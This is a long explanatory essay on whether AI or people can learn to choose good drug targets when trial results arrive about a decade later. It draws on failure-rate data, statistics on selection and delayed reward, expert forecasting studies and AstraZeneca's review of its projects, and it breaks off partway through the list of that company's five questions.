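# Can research taste be trained when feedback arrives a decade later?

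## How drug targets are chosen and when the result is known

Research taste is the ability to pick, before doing the work, questions and approaches that will prove worth pursuing. Scientists mostly acquire it by choosing something, seeing what comes of it, and choosing again. In drug development, a company commits early to a target, the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that its drug is meant to act on. It then works for about ten years before results in patients show whether the choice was good, and most choices turn out badly. AI systems can now propose targets and many other kinds of hypotheses. Whether they can also learn to choose well among them depends on what they can learn from, if anything, before the final result arrives.

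### What a target is and how companies pick one

Drug developers choose a target for a particular disease, on the hypothesis that acting on the target will help against that disease. The same protein can be a good target for one disease and a poor one for another, so each choice is a target–disease pair. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, extracted 29,476 such pairs from a commercial database of drug programmes added since 2000.

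The modern idea of a drug target is fairly recent. In Decoding Bio's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell, who runs a biotech company and has long studied the industry's productivity, says that pharmacologists in the 1960s gave different compounds to living tissue, watched how it responded, and inferred that there must be various types of receptor, without knowing what a receptor physically was. By the 1980s and 1990s, a target had come to mean a single protein made from a single gene. That definition suited an industrial routine in which chemists screen large numbers of compounds for ones that bind the protein tightly, improve the best through repeated rounds of designing, making and testing, and leave the messier biology for later. Scannell points out that many drugs bind to several things besides their official target. Approval is therefore strong evidence that a drug works, but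 somewhat weaker evidence that it works through that target.

Companies choose targets based on laboratory experiments, animal models, human genetics (whether natural variants in the target's gene change the risk of the disease) and what their competitors are doing. Competitors have a strong influence. Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*, the companion to an essay on drug discovery, cites an L.E.K. Consulting analysis of the 2024 pipeline, which found that about a quarter of some 13,600 drug–target pairs involved just 37 targets. The number of new targets entering the pipeline each year had fallen from around 100 before the pandemic to 30, while the pipeline as a whole had nearly doubled since 2015. Internal politics matters too. Scannell describes a friend who was due to present a project to a portfolio committee, with detailed maps of the biological pathways. Colleagues told the friend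 to come back with three or four boxes and a couple of arrows, because the board would never approve anything more complicated.

### From target to approved drug

Suppose a company decides that blocking a certain protein will slow Alzheimer's disease. Its chemists spend some years finding a compound that blocks the protein and behaves acceptably in cells and animals. The company then nominates a candidate, the one compound it will try to test in people. The stages after nomination are well documented. The usual reference is a 2010 model by Paul and colleagues, which Deep Phenotype sets out phase by phase.

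| Stage | What happens | Months in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Preclinical development | The company completes the laboratory and animal work that regulators require before a first human dose | 12 |
| Phase I | A small group, often healthy volunteers, takes the drug, mainly to test its safety | 18 |
| Phase II | Patients with the disease take it, for first signs of efficacy (whether it improves the disease) | 30 |
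| Phase III | Larger groups of patients take it, often in comparison with existing treatments, to confirm efficacy | 30 |
| Submission to launch | The regulator reviews the evidence and the company brings the drug to market | 18 |
| **Total** | | **108** |

Measured times are close to the model's. DiMasi and colleagues (2016), whose figures Deep Phenotype also reports, found a mean of 80.8 months from the first human dose to submission, compared with 78 in the model, and a further 16 months of regulatory review. Times vary widely between diseases. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) reports a median time in trials of 5.9 to 7.2 years outside cancer and 13.1 years for cancer drugs.

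These figures exclude the years before nomination. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, give an average of 14 years from the initial idea for a therapy to its launch. Subtracting the model's nine years leaves about five for the early laboratory work. Phase I reveals little about the choice of target, since it chiefly tests whether the molecule is safe and how the body handles it. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that Phase II tests the target hypothesis itself. On these figures, Phase II ends roughly ten years after the original idea, and Phase III two and a half years after that. Bad news tends to come before good news because a target can fail in Phase II, while encouraging Phase II results still have to be confirmed in Phase III.

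Under Deep Phenotype's assumptions, AI could save between 11.6 and 18.6 of the 108 months, or 11% to 17%. Deep Phenotype divides the total into 54 months of treating and observing patients, 16 of regulatory review, 12 of preclinical work, and 26 of overhead such as opening trial sites, recruiting patients and cleaning data. It assumes that AI could remove 40% to 60% of the overhead and 10% to 25% of the preclinical work, but none of the rest. Faster computing can't shorten the 54 months because, to learn whether a drug slows a disease, doctors have to give it to patients and wait to see whether the disease progresses.

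This range is one organisation's estimate, and others might not share its assumptions. If patient observation takes up 40% of the time instead of half, for example, the saving rises to between 15% and 23%. Vendors of AI tools often promise to cut trial times by 30% to 50%, but Deep Phenotype argues that these promises mostly concern the overhead. Even the top of its original range would only cut nine years to about seven and a half. A larger saving would have to come from measurements that show early whether a drug is working, so that doctors need not follow patients for so long.

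### How often projects fail, and why

By the usual estimate, about one in ten drugs that enter Phase I is approved. Published figures vary, and much of the variation comes from how researchers count. Wong and colleagues got 13.8% by following each programme, meaning one drug for one disease, from start to finish. If their records showed a drug in Phase I and Phase III but had no Phase II trial, they assumed it had passed Phase II. Earlier studies, which multiplied together the success rates for each phase, reported 10.4% and 9.6%. When Wong and colleagues applied that older method to their own data, they got 6.9%.

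Schuhmacher and colleagues calculated success rates without breaking them down by trial phase. For each of 18 large companies, they divided the number of new drugs that the US regulator approved by the number of new active ingredients that the company had put into trials between 2006 and 2022. The average was 14.3%, and individual companies ranged from about 8% to 23%. That spread is not a reliable ranking of the companies by taste, because they work on different diseases and success rates vary widely by disease. In the data of Wong and colleagues, 3.4% of cancer programmes succeeded, compared with 33.4% of programmes for infectious disease vaccines.

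Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives a lower and more recent figure of 6.7% for 2014 to 2023, with only 28% of programmes getting through Phase II. This figure was calculated by multiplying the success rates of each phase, so it should be compared with the 6.9%, not the 13.8%. Still, Norstella reports that the rate has fallen in each successive analysis, so some of the decline is probably real. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 publications and found that on average about 91% of drugs entering trials failed in the 2010s, about the same as in the 1960s (90%), though the failure rate dipped to around 80% in between. Several members of the team belong to organisations that promote alternatives to animal testing, and they use the numbers to argue for those alternatives, but their failure rates agree with other estimates.

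Drugs fail most often for lack of efficacy. Deep Phenotype cites Hwang and colleagues (2016), who followed 640 new drugs that had reached the late, decisive trials. Just over half failed. Of those failures, 57% were for inadequate efficacy, 22% for commercial or funding reasons and 17% for safety. All 640 drugs had presumably looked promising enough in the laboratory to justify funding the trials.

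A drug can fail for efficacy even if its target was right. It may not have reached the diseased tissue in sufficient amounts, or the trial may have been too small, used the wrong dose or enrolled the wrong patients. Nobody has a good count of how many failures were due to the target, the drug or the trial. When a past project is recorded as "failed for efficacy", people trying to learn from it therefore can't tell from that label alone whether the target was wrong.

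### Taste and execution

These explanations also help separate research taste from skill in carrying out research. Two teams working on the Alzheimer's project could fail for different reasons. One might execute badly and make a compound that barely gets into the brain. The other might make a compound that blocks the protein as planned and run a flawless trial, but its patients would decline at the same rate as before because the protein has little to do with the disease. This team would have executed well but chosen its target badly, and more skill in the lab would not have saved its project.

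The industry has become much better at some parts of execution. According to figures from Kola and Landis (2004), cited in Deep Phenotype, about 40% of failures around 1991 came from drugs that the body absorbed or processed poorly. Companies began testing for these problems early with quick, cheap laboratory assays, and by 2000 the share had fallen to about 10%. Efficacy did not improve over the same period.

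AstraZeneca's experience also suggests that a company can get much better at running projects and still have trouble knowing which ones to run. After the company imposed stricter rules on how its teams validated targets, checked that drugs reached them and selected patients, the share of its candidates that made it from nomination through Phase III rose from 4% to 19%. By the company's account, the remaining failures were mostly projects whose scientific hypothesis was wrong. That account is an interpretation, not a count, and the new rules also covered the choice of target, so the improvement can't be credited to execution alone. In his interview with Decoding Bio, Scannell similarly complains that people treat drug research as manufacturing, where the aim is to make and test more things faster, when it is really a series of decisions.

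### How a model could learn to choose

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Developers train it by gradually adjusting the numbers inside the function so that it assigns higher probabilities to the words that actually come next in example texts. These examples can be general text or something more specific, such as descriptions of old drug projects, each followed by the project's outcome.

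Training by reward does not require worked answers. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This is easiest when a program can check the answer immediately, as with many mathematics problems and pieces of code. No program can do that for the choice of a protein as a target for Alzheimer's disease.

AI alignment researchers face the same problem of choosing what to work on. They study how to make AI systems do what people intend and how to detect when the systems do not. A researcher might look for a training method that makes a model more honest, or for a test that detects when a model behaves well only while it believes someone is watching. AI companies have begun to give some of this work to AI agents, which therefore need research taste too. Some of the most important results concern systems that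 nobody has built yet.

### More hypotheses than anyone can test

When ideas were scarce and slow to produce, a laboratory could get by with moderate judgment about which of them to test, but AI is changing that. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK. The main results, as reported in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026), are that 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection.

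These are scientists' own impressions, and most respondents did not report a growing backlog. The researchers also recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted unusually keen users of AI. A bigger limitation is that the study did not assess the quality of the waiting hypotheses, as Codreanu said in an interview for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026). Codreanu guessed that many were at least worth considering. If so, scientists need a way to choose among them, because a laboratory that can run ten experiments gains nothing from having a thousand ideas instead of a hundred unless it can tell which ten to test.

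Codreanu is optimistic that AI can help here too, perhaps by scoring each hypothesis for feasibility, novelty and expected value. These are hard to weigh against one another, since the ideas that are easiest to test are often the least interesting. About half of the scientists in the survey said AI was already encouraging safer projects in their own work, which may be a small sign that feasibility gets more weight than novelty when nobody sets the weights deliberately.

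Models have started to influence the choice. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT, and found that scientists exploring new directions often ask it to propose what to investigate. ChatGPT will always propose something, so the question for drug targets is whether training can make its proposals good when the result of a choice takes ten years to arrive and is usually a failure. The question is even harder for alignment research, where the result may arrive too late to be useful.

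## What a ten-year delay does to learning

People who complain about slow feedback in drug research are describing several problems, and fixing one may not fix the others. Suppose trial results arrived overnight but nothing else changed. A company could correct its mistakes much sooner and learn from them while they were fresh. But trials would still be expensive, so the company would still run few of them. It would still see results only for the targets it chose to test, and it would often not know why a drug failed.

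### Few rounds and few finished projects

A scientist who picks a target at 30 finds out at about 40 whether it was a good pick. A 40-year career therefore has room for about four rounds in which one result can inform the next choice. Companies get around this partly by running many projects side by side. But a company that starts 50 projects this year has to pick all 50 before the first result comes in, so a flaw in how it picks affects all 50.

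AI removes part of this problem, because a model can train in days on decades of results from many companies. But if a model picks targets in 2026 by a method nobody has used before, the results of those choices will come in around 2036, probably long after its developers have replaced it.

The number of finished projects is a separate limit, and a made-up example shows how tight it is. Suppose 15% of one chooser's projects end in an approved drug, compared with 10% of another's. That is a big difference commercially, since the first chooser gets half as many drugs again from the same number of attempts. How many projects must each finish before a statistical test can tell them apart? By the usual convention, the test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when the choosers are equally good (counting errors in either direction), and should detect a real difference of this size 80%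 of the time. The number of projects each chooser needs is then roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

The 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The middle term measures how much luck affects a single success-or-failure result for each chooser. The last term is the square of the gap between the two success rates, so small gaps take many more projects to detect. Telling 20% from 10% takes about 200 projects per chooser, while telling 12% from 10% takes about 3,800. A company that finished 20 projects a year would need 34 years to reach 680.

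A model that learns from outcomes faces much the same arithmetic. To find out whether some property of a target raises the success rate from 10% to 15%, it has to compare projects with and without that property. It can favor whichever group is ahead so far without waiting for statistical significance. But after 50 projects in each group, the group with the 10% rate would be tied or ahead about a quarter of the time.

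### Results that are still pending

Recent projects best reflect current science, but most of them have no result yet. Deep Phenotype cites L.E.K. Consulting's count of roughly 350 novel targets that entered the industry's pipeline between 2020 and 2024. About 70% had not yet reached human trials.

Failures arrive sooner than successes, so leaving unfinished projects out of the data underestimates the success rate. Imagine 100 projects that entered human trials six years ago, 15 of which will eventually produce an approved drug. Suppose 51 of the 85 eventual failures have already ended, and the other 49 projects are still running. The measured success rate is zero whether the unfinished projects are left out or counted as failures. A model trained on either version would predict that anything companies have recently started doing will fail.

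### Targets that nobody tested

A company that rejects a target rarely finds out whether it would have worked. If it wrongly rejects a whole class of targets, it won't discover the mistake from its own records. A competitor's trial sometimes supplies the missing result, but competitors concentrate on the same few dozen targets, so most new results are about targets the industry already knows well.

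Selection can also make a useful signal look useless. Suppose a company funds a target only if the genetic evidence is strong or a drug against it has worked spectacularly in mice. Every funded project with weak genetics then has spectacular mouse results. If both kinds of evidence predict success, funded projects with weak genetics may succeed about as often as those with strong genetics. A model trained on the company's records would then give genetics no weight, although genetics would matter a lot among all the targets the company had considered.

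Bender, Scannell, Shaywitz and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, give a related example from chemistry. Researchers calculated which chemical features best separated a set of bitter compounds from a set of non-bitter ones. The top features were pieces of sugar rings. Many natural products are bitter and many have sugars attached, so the sugar ring mainly indicated that a compound was a natural product and did not explain its taste. Bender and colleagues add that chemists' choices about which compounds to make commonly create similar biases in chemical data, and that these are often harder to spot.

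Statisticians can correct for some of this by giving extra weight to projects that a company was unlikely to choose but chose anyway. This only works if every kind of target had some chance of being chosen, because weighting can't make up for a kind that nobody tested. A company could fill the gap by funding a few rejected projects at random. The results would be very informative, but each project would take years of work on a target that the company's scientists had advised against.

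### Lessons that go out of date

By the time a result arrives, the conditions that produced it have changed. In his interview with Decoding Bio, Scannell describes a problem he calls "better than the Beatles", in which each new drug has to beat a growing back catalogue of good, mostly cheap, older ones. A target that would have been an excellent choice in 1990 may be a poor one today because a generic pill already treats the disease. Regulators have also become more cautious since the thalidomide scandal. A target can also become a better choice, as when chemists learn to make a new kind of molecule that can reach it.

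Scannell observed that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending halved about every nine years from 1950, a trend known as Eroom's Law. The decline stopped around 2010, and the number has been roughly flat since. The decline reflects rising costs as well as failures, so it doesn't show that companies got worse at choosing projects, but it does suggest how much the business can change over a few ten-year rounds. A model can adapt by giving old projects less weight, but then it has even fewer cases to learn from.

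Companies also stop projects for commercial or funding reasons before they learn whether the biological target was right. Many of the late-stage failures that Hwang and colleagues attributed to these reasons may therefore provide little evidence about the target.

### What a failure shows about the target

A second invented example concerns blame. Suppose 30% of the targets a company chooses are right, and that a project with a right target succeeds half the time, because the molecule or the trial may still let it down. Projects with a wrong target always fail. Out of 100 projects:

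| | Succeed | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Right target (30) | 15 | 15 |
| Wrong target (70) | 0 | 70 |

Of the 85 failures, 15, or about 18%, had the right target. So after ten years of work and a failed trial, the company should lower its confidence that the target is right only from 30% to 18%. A second failure, with a different drug, would lower it to about 10% if the two failures were independent. Often they won't be, because the second team may repeat the first team's mistake, such as enrolling the wrong patients.

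In this example a success proves that the target was right, but real successes are weaker evidence. Scannell points out that the accepted explanation of how lithium works has changed during his career, while lithium has gone on working. Researchers first thought that drugs that block VEGF, a signal that helps tumours grow blood vessels, worked by starving tumours. Later they thought the drugs made the vessels more normal, which let chemotherapy get in. If 2% of wrong-target projects succeeded through some other effect of the drug, about 9% of the successes in the example would be credited to the wrong target.

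Better records would make failures more informative, but the failures would not arrive sooner. Suppose the company checks that its drug reaches the diseased tissue and blocks the target there, and also runs a sound trial, so that a right target now succeeds 90% of the time. A failure then lowers the company's confidence that the target is right from 30% to about 4%. Companies often lack the measurements for this. Deep Phenotype cites a 2022 review by Sun and colleagues, who note that nobody systematically collects data on how much of a drug reaches the diseased tissue.

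Some drug chemists were already getting more out of each test in the early 1970s. Scannell recalls hearing about this from Brian Warrington, a chemist who worked with James Black on drugs to reduce stomach acid. The team did some of its work in live animals, where it could measure acid production, drug levels and side effects together. Each round was slow and expensive and covered very few compounds, but the chemists learned a great deal from it. Later teams that first optimised how tightly a compound bound its target often ended up with compounds that were bad in other ways, and by then it was too late to fix them.

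### What methods for delayed reward can recover

Machine-learning researchers have long worked on delayed outcomes. Online advertisers, for instance, know within a second whether someone has clicked on an advert, but that person may not buy anything for another week. Yesterday's clicks may still lead to purchases, so rather than count them as failures, advertisers can jointly estimate the chance that a person who clicks will ever buy and how long buyers usually take.

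The same approach would help with the 100 projects that entered trials six years ago. Suppose older, completed projects show that 15% succeed, that no success takes less than six years, and that 60% of failures, or 51 of these projects, have ended by then. Of the 49 still running, 15 should succeed, so each has about a 31% chance, up from 15% at the start. A model can then learn from the pending projects instead of discarding them or counting them as failures. The estimate doesn't identify which 15 will succeed, and it depends on the old timings. If companies now stop weak projects earlier, the remaining projects are more likely to succeed than the estimate suggests.

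Another method, temporal-difference learning, deals with long sequences of steps that lead to a single result. The model keeps a value function, which is an estimate for each stage of how likely a project at that stage is to succeed in the end. A simple learner would wait for the final result and then adjust its estimates. A temporal-difference learner adjusts as soon as a project moves to its next stage, using the estimate for the next stage in place of the result:

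new value of this stage = old value + α × (value of next stage − old value)

Here α is a small number that sets how far the estimate moves each time. Suppose the model estimates a 15% chance of success for projects entering Phase II and 55% for those entering Phase III. With α at 0.1, when a project passes Phase II, the model raises its estimate for Phase II entrants from 15% to 19%. When a project fails, the next value is zero, and the estimate drops to 13.5%. The model updates straight away in both cases, which for a project that passed is about four years before a drug could reach the market.

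The 55% figure ultimately comes from projects that finished Phase III, and any error in it spreads back to every earlier stage. More importantly for choosing targets, temporal-difference learning can save the four years after Phase II, but not the ten years before the Phase II result. Saving those ten years would require an earlier measurement with good predictive validity (one that correlates well with the final outcome), and people can only check that correlation against actual outcomes.

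These methods have worked very well in board games, even though a program playing Go may make a hundred or more moves before it gets the result. It can play millions of games against itself, so the wait within each game hardly matters. An essay on the blog Nintil credits the success of AI in Go and chess, and much of the progress in self-driving cars, to plentiful data and simulators that are very close to the real thing. Nobody can yet simulate a human body that well. Better algorithms can learn sooner and use more of the evidence, but they would still have only a few hundred finished drug projects to learn from.

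### Why AI has advanced where feedback is quick

Two publications in 2026 explained AI's uneven record in drug research by the quality of feedback. One is an essay by Daphne Koller, a machine-learning researcher who founded the drug company insitro. According to the summary in insitro's *Introducing Deep Phenotype*, she argues that AI is producing "better keys" (molecules) for the "wrong locks" (targets). The other is the Perspective by Bender and colleagues in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*. Shaywitz (2026), one of its co-authors, sets out both arguments in *AI in Drug R&D*.

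Koller divides drug discovery into three tasks: finding the mechanism behind a disease, making a drug that acts on it, and matching the drug to patients. AI has made its most visible progress in the second. Koller attributes this to AI improving rapidly when it can try something, get a fast, accurate and cheap score, and try again. Compilers give such scores for code, and many laboratory tests give them for molecules. Only a trial in patients gives a definitive score for the choice of mechanism.

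Koller's three adjectives address different problems. Fast scores allow more rounds, cheap scores allow more cases, and accurate scores make it clearer what went wrong. None of them fixes selection, because a laboratory could keep running a fast, cheap and accurate test on the same 37 targets.

Koller also argues that the necessary biology is mostly unmeasured. Deep Phenotype, which insitro publishes, estimates that switching off each human gene in turn, in each of a few hundred cell types, would take about ten million different experiments. Existing data cover about ten thousand distinct changes to cells, in fewer than a hundred settings, yet they already take up more storage than the database of protein structures predicted by Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. AlphaFold's developers could pool data from every species because protein folding follows much the same rules in all of them, but researchers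 who study Alzheimer's disease can't do the same.

Bender and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with an economic model. They compared equal improvements in the speed, cost and success rate of different stages of drug development, and found that raising clinical success, especially around Phase II, would help most. Much of the AI work goes into finding ligands, molecules that bind a given target, because that is where the labelled data are. Shaywitz compares this to looking for lost keys under the streetlight. Public databases hold more than a million ligands, while only a few thousand drugs are on the market.

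Both groups are probably right about where AI has helped so far, but their evidence about what it can do is weaker. The business of Koller's company, insitro, is measuring human biology and using AI to find targets in the results, so the essay recommends roughly what insitro does. The delay also hides both good and bad choices. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, report that investors have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade and that very few of the resulting medicines have got past Phase II. That is fair criticism of companies that promised to shorten the timeline, but it is weak evidence about their taste in targets, because a medicine for even an excellent target chosen with AI in 2022 would probably still be some years from the end of Phase II.

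### Can reasoning stand in for outcomes?

The best reply to Koller and Bender is that a general reasoner may need few outcomes of its own. AlphaFold and Go programs learned mainly from large numbers of examples in one domain. A large language model starts with much of what people have written about biology, including how earlier drugs failed, and can reason from that to a new case. Whatever judgment human experts have about drug targets must also come mostly from other people's work and from understanding how the body works, because nobody develops good judgment from four results of their own.

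When each attempt is expensive, a good explanation helps you choose where to search. Nintil quotes a version of this idea from the physicist Michael Nielsen, who says that someone can make a sundial with only a hazy idea of the solar system, but making an atomic clock takes a deep understanding of physics. AI developers could do without such explanations because their attempts were cheap, but drug developers' attempts are expensive, so understanding should be especially valuable to them.

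In the earlier example, 30% of the targets are right. Suppose a reasoner uses existing knowledge to sort them into two equal piles, one with 50% right and the other with 10%. If the company picks only from the better pile, its success rate rises from 15% to 25% without anyone having to run a new trial first.

Some evidence suggests that general models can use biological knowledge without special training. Drug Target Review describes CLADD, a Genentech system in which several language-model agents look up and combine information to answer questions about drugs. It outperformed specialized models at predicting which drugs bind which targets and which compounds are toxic. Those skills are useful, but researchers can check the answers against existing data. It is harder to predict whether a new target will help patients, because nobody has the answer yet.

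The reply therefore depends on how much of the relevant knowledge already exists. Vas Narasimhan, who runs Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, says we understand only about 5% of what happens in the human body (Kahan 2026, for the Israeli news site ynet). That can only be a rough impression, but he has a stake in both pharmaceuticals and AI. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* accepts that a superhuman AI could help researchers decide which experiments to run, but argues that it can't simulate the course of a disease that nobody has fully recorded in a living body. Reis-Filho and Chang found that their AI agents' conclusions changed as the evidence changed, even though the models stayed the same. They see this as showing both the agents' power and their present limit, since analysis can't supply the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

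People also write down a skewed sample of what they know. Scannell says that an exciting false positive does more for an academic career than a boring true negative. He found that company scientists often knew a great deal about the weaknesses of their laboratory models but rarely called them rubbish, for fear that managers would cut their programmes. An AI model that learns from documents will miss much of this knowledge, although it might pick some up from companies' internal records.

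The reply still holds, because a reasoner can choose better than people do now without understanding the whole body. Koller accepts that drug developers can manage without a complete causal model of human biology. Shaywitz adds that human genetics, or a pattern that AI finds in the data, may predict outcomes even when nobody can fully explain why. In Nuwer's interview *Aviv Regev* (2026), Regev, who leads research at Genentech, says AI can fill some of the gaps in what experiments capture and guide the collection of more data. A reasoner could use existing knowledge to decide what to measure next, so it would not have to rely on that knowledge alone.

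It would be harder to show that the reasoner had good taste. Telling a 25% success rate from a 15% one takes about 250 finished projects in each group. Even if a reasoner had excellent taste from its first day, drug companies would have to decide whether to follow its advice long before its own results could justify trusting it.

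## How well experts, companies and AI platforms have chosen so far

People have been choosing drug targets for decades without AI. If some of them have become good at it, the skill exists and a model might learn it too. If nobody has, the feedback may be too slow to learn from, or there may not be much to learn.

### When experience produces good judgment

Psychologists have a fairly clear account of when to trust an expert's intuition. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that experts' hunches are often wrong, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and nurses whose hunches were remarkably good. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they jointly concluded that good intuition requires an environment regular enough to contain reliable cues, and long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Nurses in neonatal intensive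 care had both, and some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. Experts who make long-range political forecasts have neither, and Philip Tetlock found that they did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

Target choice partly meets the first condition. Targets with genetic support succeed more often than others, so the results aren't random, but the known cues are weak and most targets that have them still fail. Target choice clearly doesn't meet the second condition, because feedback takes about ten years and a failed trial often leaves the company unsure whether to blame the target. Learning from competitors is also difficult because, according to *Why CEOs need advanced education and training for optimizing decisions*, companies usually keep the reasons for their successes confidential and obscure the reasons for their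 failures to protect their image.

In these conditions people can easily mistake luck for skill. Suppose 1,000 scientists each pick four targets over a career, and every pick has a 10% chance of success. About 52 of them will have at least two successes by luck alone. Their colleagues will probably credit them with good taste, and they may believe it themselves. Kahneman and Klein warn that people can't tell from the inside whether a confident judgment comes from real skill, and that expertise in one task often doesn't extend to related tasks. A chemist who gets test results on new molecules every week may be a real expert on molecules but feel just as sure about the biology of the disease, where results almost never come back.

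Kahneman and Klein were writing about judgments that come to mind by themselves, whereas companies choose targets using committees, data and months of analysis. Their article is encouraging about formal methods. It cites a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared experts with simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies and the experts in only eight, while the rest showed no difference. Formulas do especially well when cues are weak, because they can detect a faint pattern and apply it the same way every time.

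But Kahneman and Klein say that building such a formula requires a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases, and conditions that are unlikely to change. Drug targets rarely meet these requirements. An old experiment by Lewis Goldberg suggests a partial way around the missing outcomes. Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to classify patients as psychotic or neurotic from their personality tests, then fitted a formula to each clinician's answers. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because it applied the clinician's rules consistently. A model could be trained on experts' judgments of drug targets in the same way, without any trial results. It would remove the experts' random errors but keep their systematic ones, so this only helps if the experts know something about which targets will work.

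### Can experts predict results?

Jonathan Kimmelman, Daniel Benjamin, David Mandel and others have tested this by asking scientists and doctors to put probabilities on results that weren't in yet. They score the answers with the Brier score, the average of

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives a trial an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it succeeds and 0.64 if it fails, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

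The Brier score combines two abilities, calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination means giving higher chances to the events that happen than to those that don't. It is usually measured by the AUROC, the chance that a forecaster ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5. Research taste depends mainly on discrimination, because a company can correct for a scientist who is always 20 points too optimistic, as long as the scientist ranks the projects in the right order.

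| Forecasters | What they forecast | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 138 cancer researchers | Whether mouse experiments would replicate with a statistically significant result | 0.55 | Undefined, as none replicated |
| 137 oncologists | Whether cancer trials in their own specialty would succeed | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| 104 principal investigators | Whether their own trials would succeed | 0.25 | 0.76 |
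| 148 breast and blood cancer specialists | Whether 25 cancer trials would succeed | 0.21 to 0.22 | 0.70 to 0.73 |

The cancer researchers did worst. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman, 2017), they gave the experiments an average 75% chance of replicating, but none of the five with results did. Researchers forecasting experiments close to their own work tended to do worse than those forecasting from further away, and the most confident forecasters were less accurate. Researchers with stronger publication records did somewhat better. But because all five experiments failed to replicate, anyone who always predicted failure would have scored well, so the study is better evidence of optimism than of an inability to tell good experiments from bad.

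The oncologists had the opposite problem. They had a good sense of the overall odds, expecting 34% of the trials to succeed when 40% did. But *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?* (Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues, 2021) found that they had almost no idea which trials would succeed. Averaging their forecasts improved the Brier score to 0.25, but the AUROC of the averages was only 0.43. A formula using only past success rates had a better Brier score, 0.19.

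Averaging forecasts helps much more when the individual forecasters know something about the subject. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, 208 academic experts forecast how 15 different incentives would affect people's effort on a simple task. Their average forecast was quite accurate and beat 96% of the individual ones. Experts with more citations or higher academic rank did no better than the others. People have much more everyday experience of what motivates people than of what shrinks tumours.

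In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) collected forecasts from 740 principal investigators, the scientists in charge of trials, about their own projects. Results for 104 of the trials were available in time for the analysis. The investigators gave their trials a 59.6% chance of success on average, and 43.3% succeeded. They were overconfident, but as a group they ranked the trials fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.76. Some of this ranking may have been easy, because the trials ranged from drugs to supplements and behavioural programmes, and at least 42 of them tested drugs that regulators had already approved.

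The same investigators were much worse at predicting whether their trials would finish on time. They gave this a 72.2% chance on average, and it happened 13.4% of the time. This fits poorly with Kahneman and Klein's account, since a missed deadline is very clear feedback and arrives years before a drug's approval. Perhaps investigators don't learn from it because funders prefer optimistic schedules. If so, quicker feedback on targets won't help much either unless companies reward people for paying attention to it.

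Only one of these studies tested whether forecasters could learn. Doussau, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*, randomly assigned half of their specialists to practise on five recently completed trials and see how accurate they had been. All the specialists then forecast trials that were still running. The Brier score was 0.21 with training and 0.22 without, which was not a significant difference, but five trials is too little practice to expect a noticeable improvement. More surprisingly, both groups did better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.70 and above, unlike the earlier oncologists.

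The two groups of cancer doctors may not differ much. Each study had well over a hundred forecasters but only a few trials, so a single surprising result could worsen nearly everyone's score. All the trials had also already passed funding decisions and ethical review, so the studies couldn't measure how well experts reject hopeless ideas. And the forecasters were judging nearly finished hypotheses, often with earlier trial data, which is presumably easier than choosing a protein to target ten years before.

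### The AstraZeneca case

A large company can see more outcomes than any one scientist, and AstraZeneca made the best-known attempt to learn from its own. Its research was less productive than the industry average between 2005 and 2010, and it then reviewed its small-molecule projects from those years to find out why they had closed. *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection* (Krol, 2014) reports that the company had let an unusually large share of its compounds through Phase I, only for them to fail in Phase II. In 40% of the projects that closed for lack of efficacy, the team said it had lacked either clear data linking the target to the disease or a well-validated animal model. Even in Phase IIb, the larger dose-finding part of Phase II, more than 40% of teams reported low confidence in their target.

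The teams apparently had doubts, and the projects went ahead anyway. If so, the company had more taste than its decisions showed. But the reviewers collected at least some of these opinions after the projects had closed, when it's easy to remember having had doubts. The reviewers also found that, among Phase II projects where the team reported a genetic link between the target and the disease, only 27% had failed. Hindsight is less likely to affect this finding because a genetic link is a matter of record, although researchers may look harder for one when a project is going well.

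In 2011 the company reorganised its decisions around five questions, which it called the "5R framework":

- **Right target:** how strong is the evidence that acting on this target will help against this disease?
- **Right tissue:** does enough of the drug reach the place where it has to work, and does it do there what it should?
- **Right safety:** is the gap between a helpful dose and a harmful one wide enough?
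- **Right patient:** which patients are most likely to benefit, and can doctors identify them?
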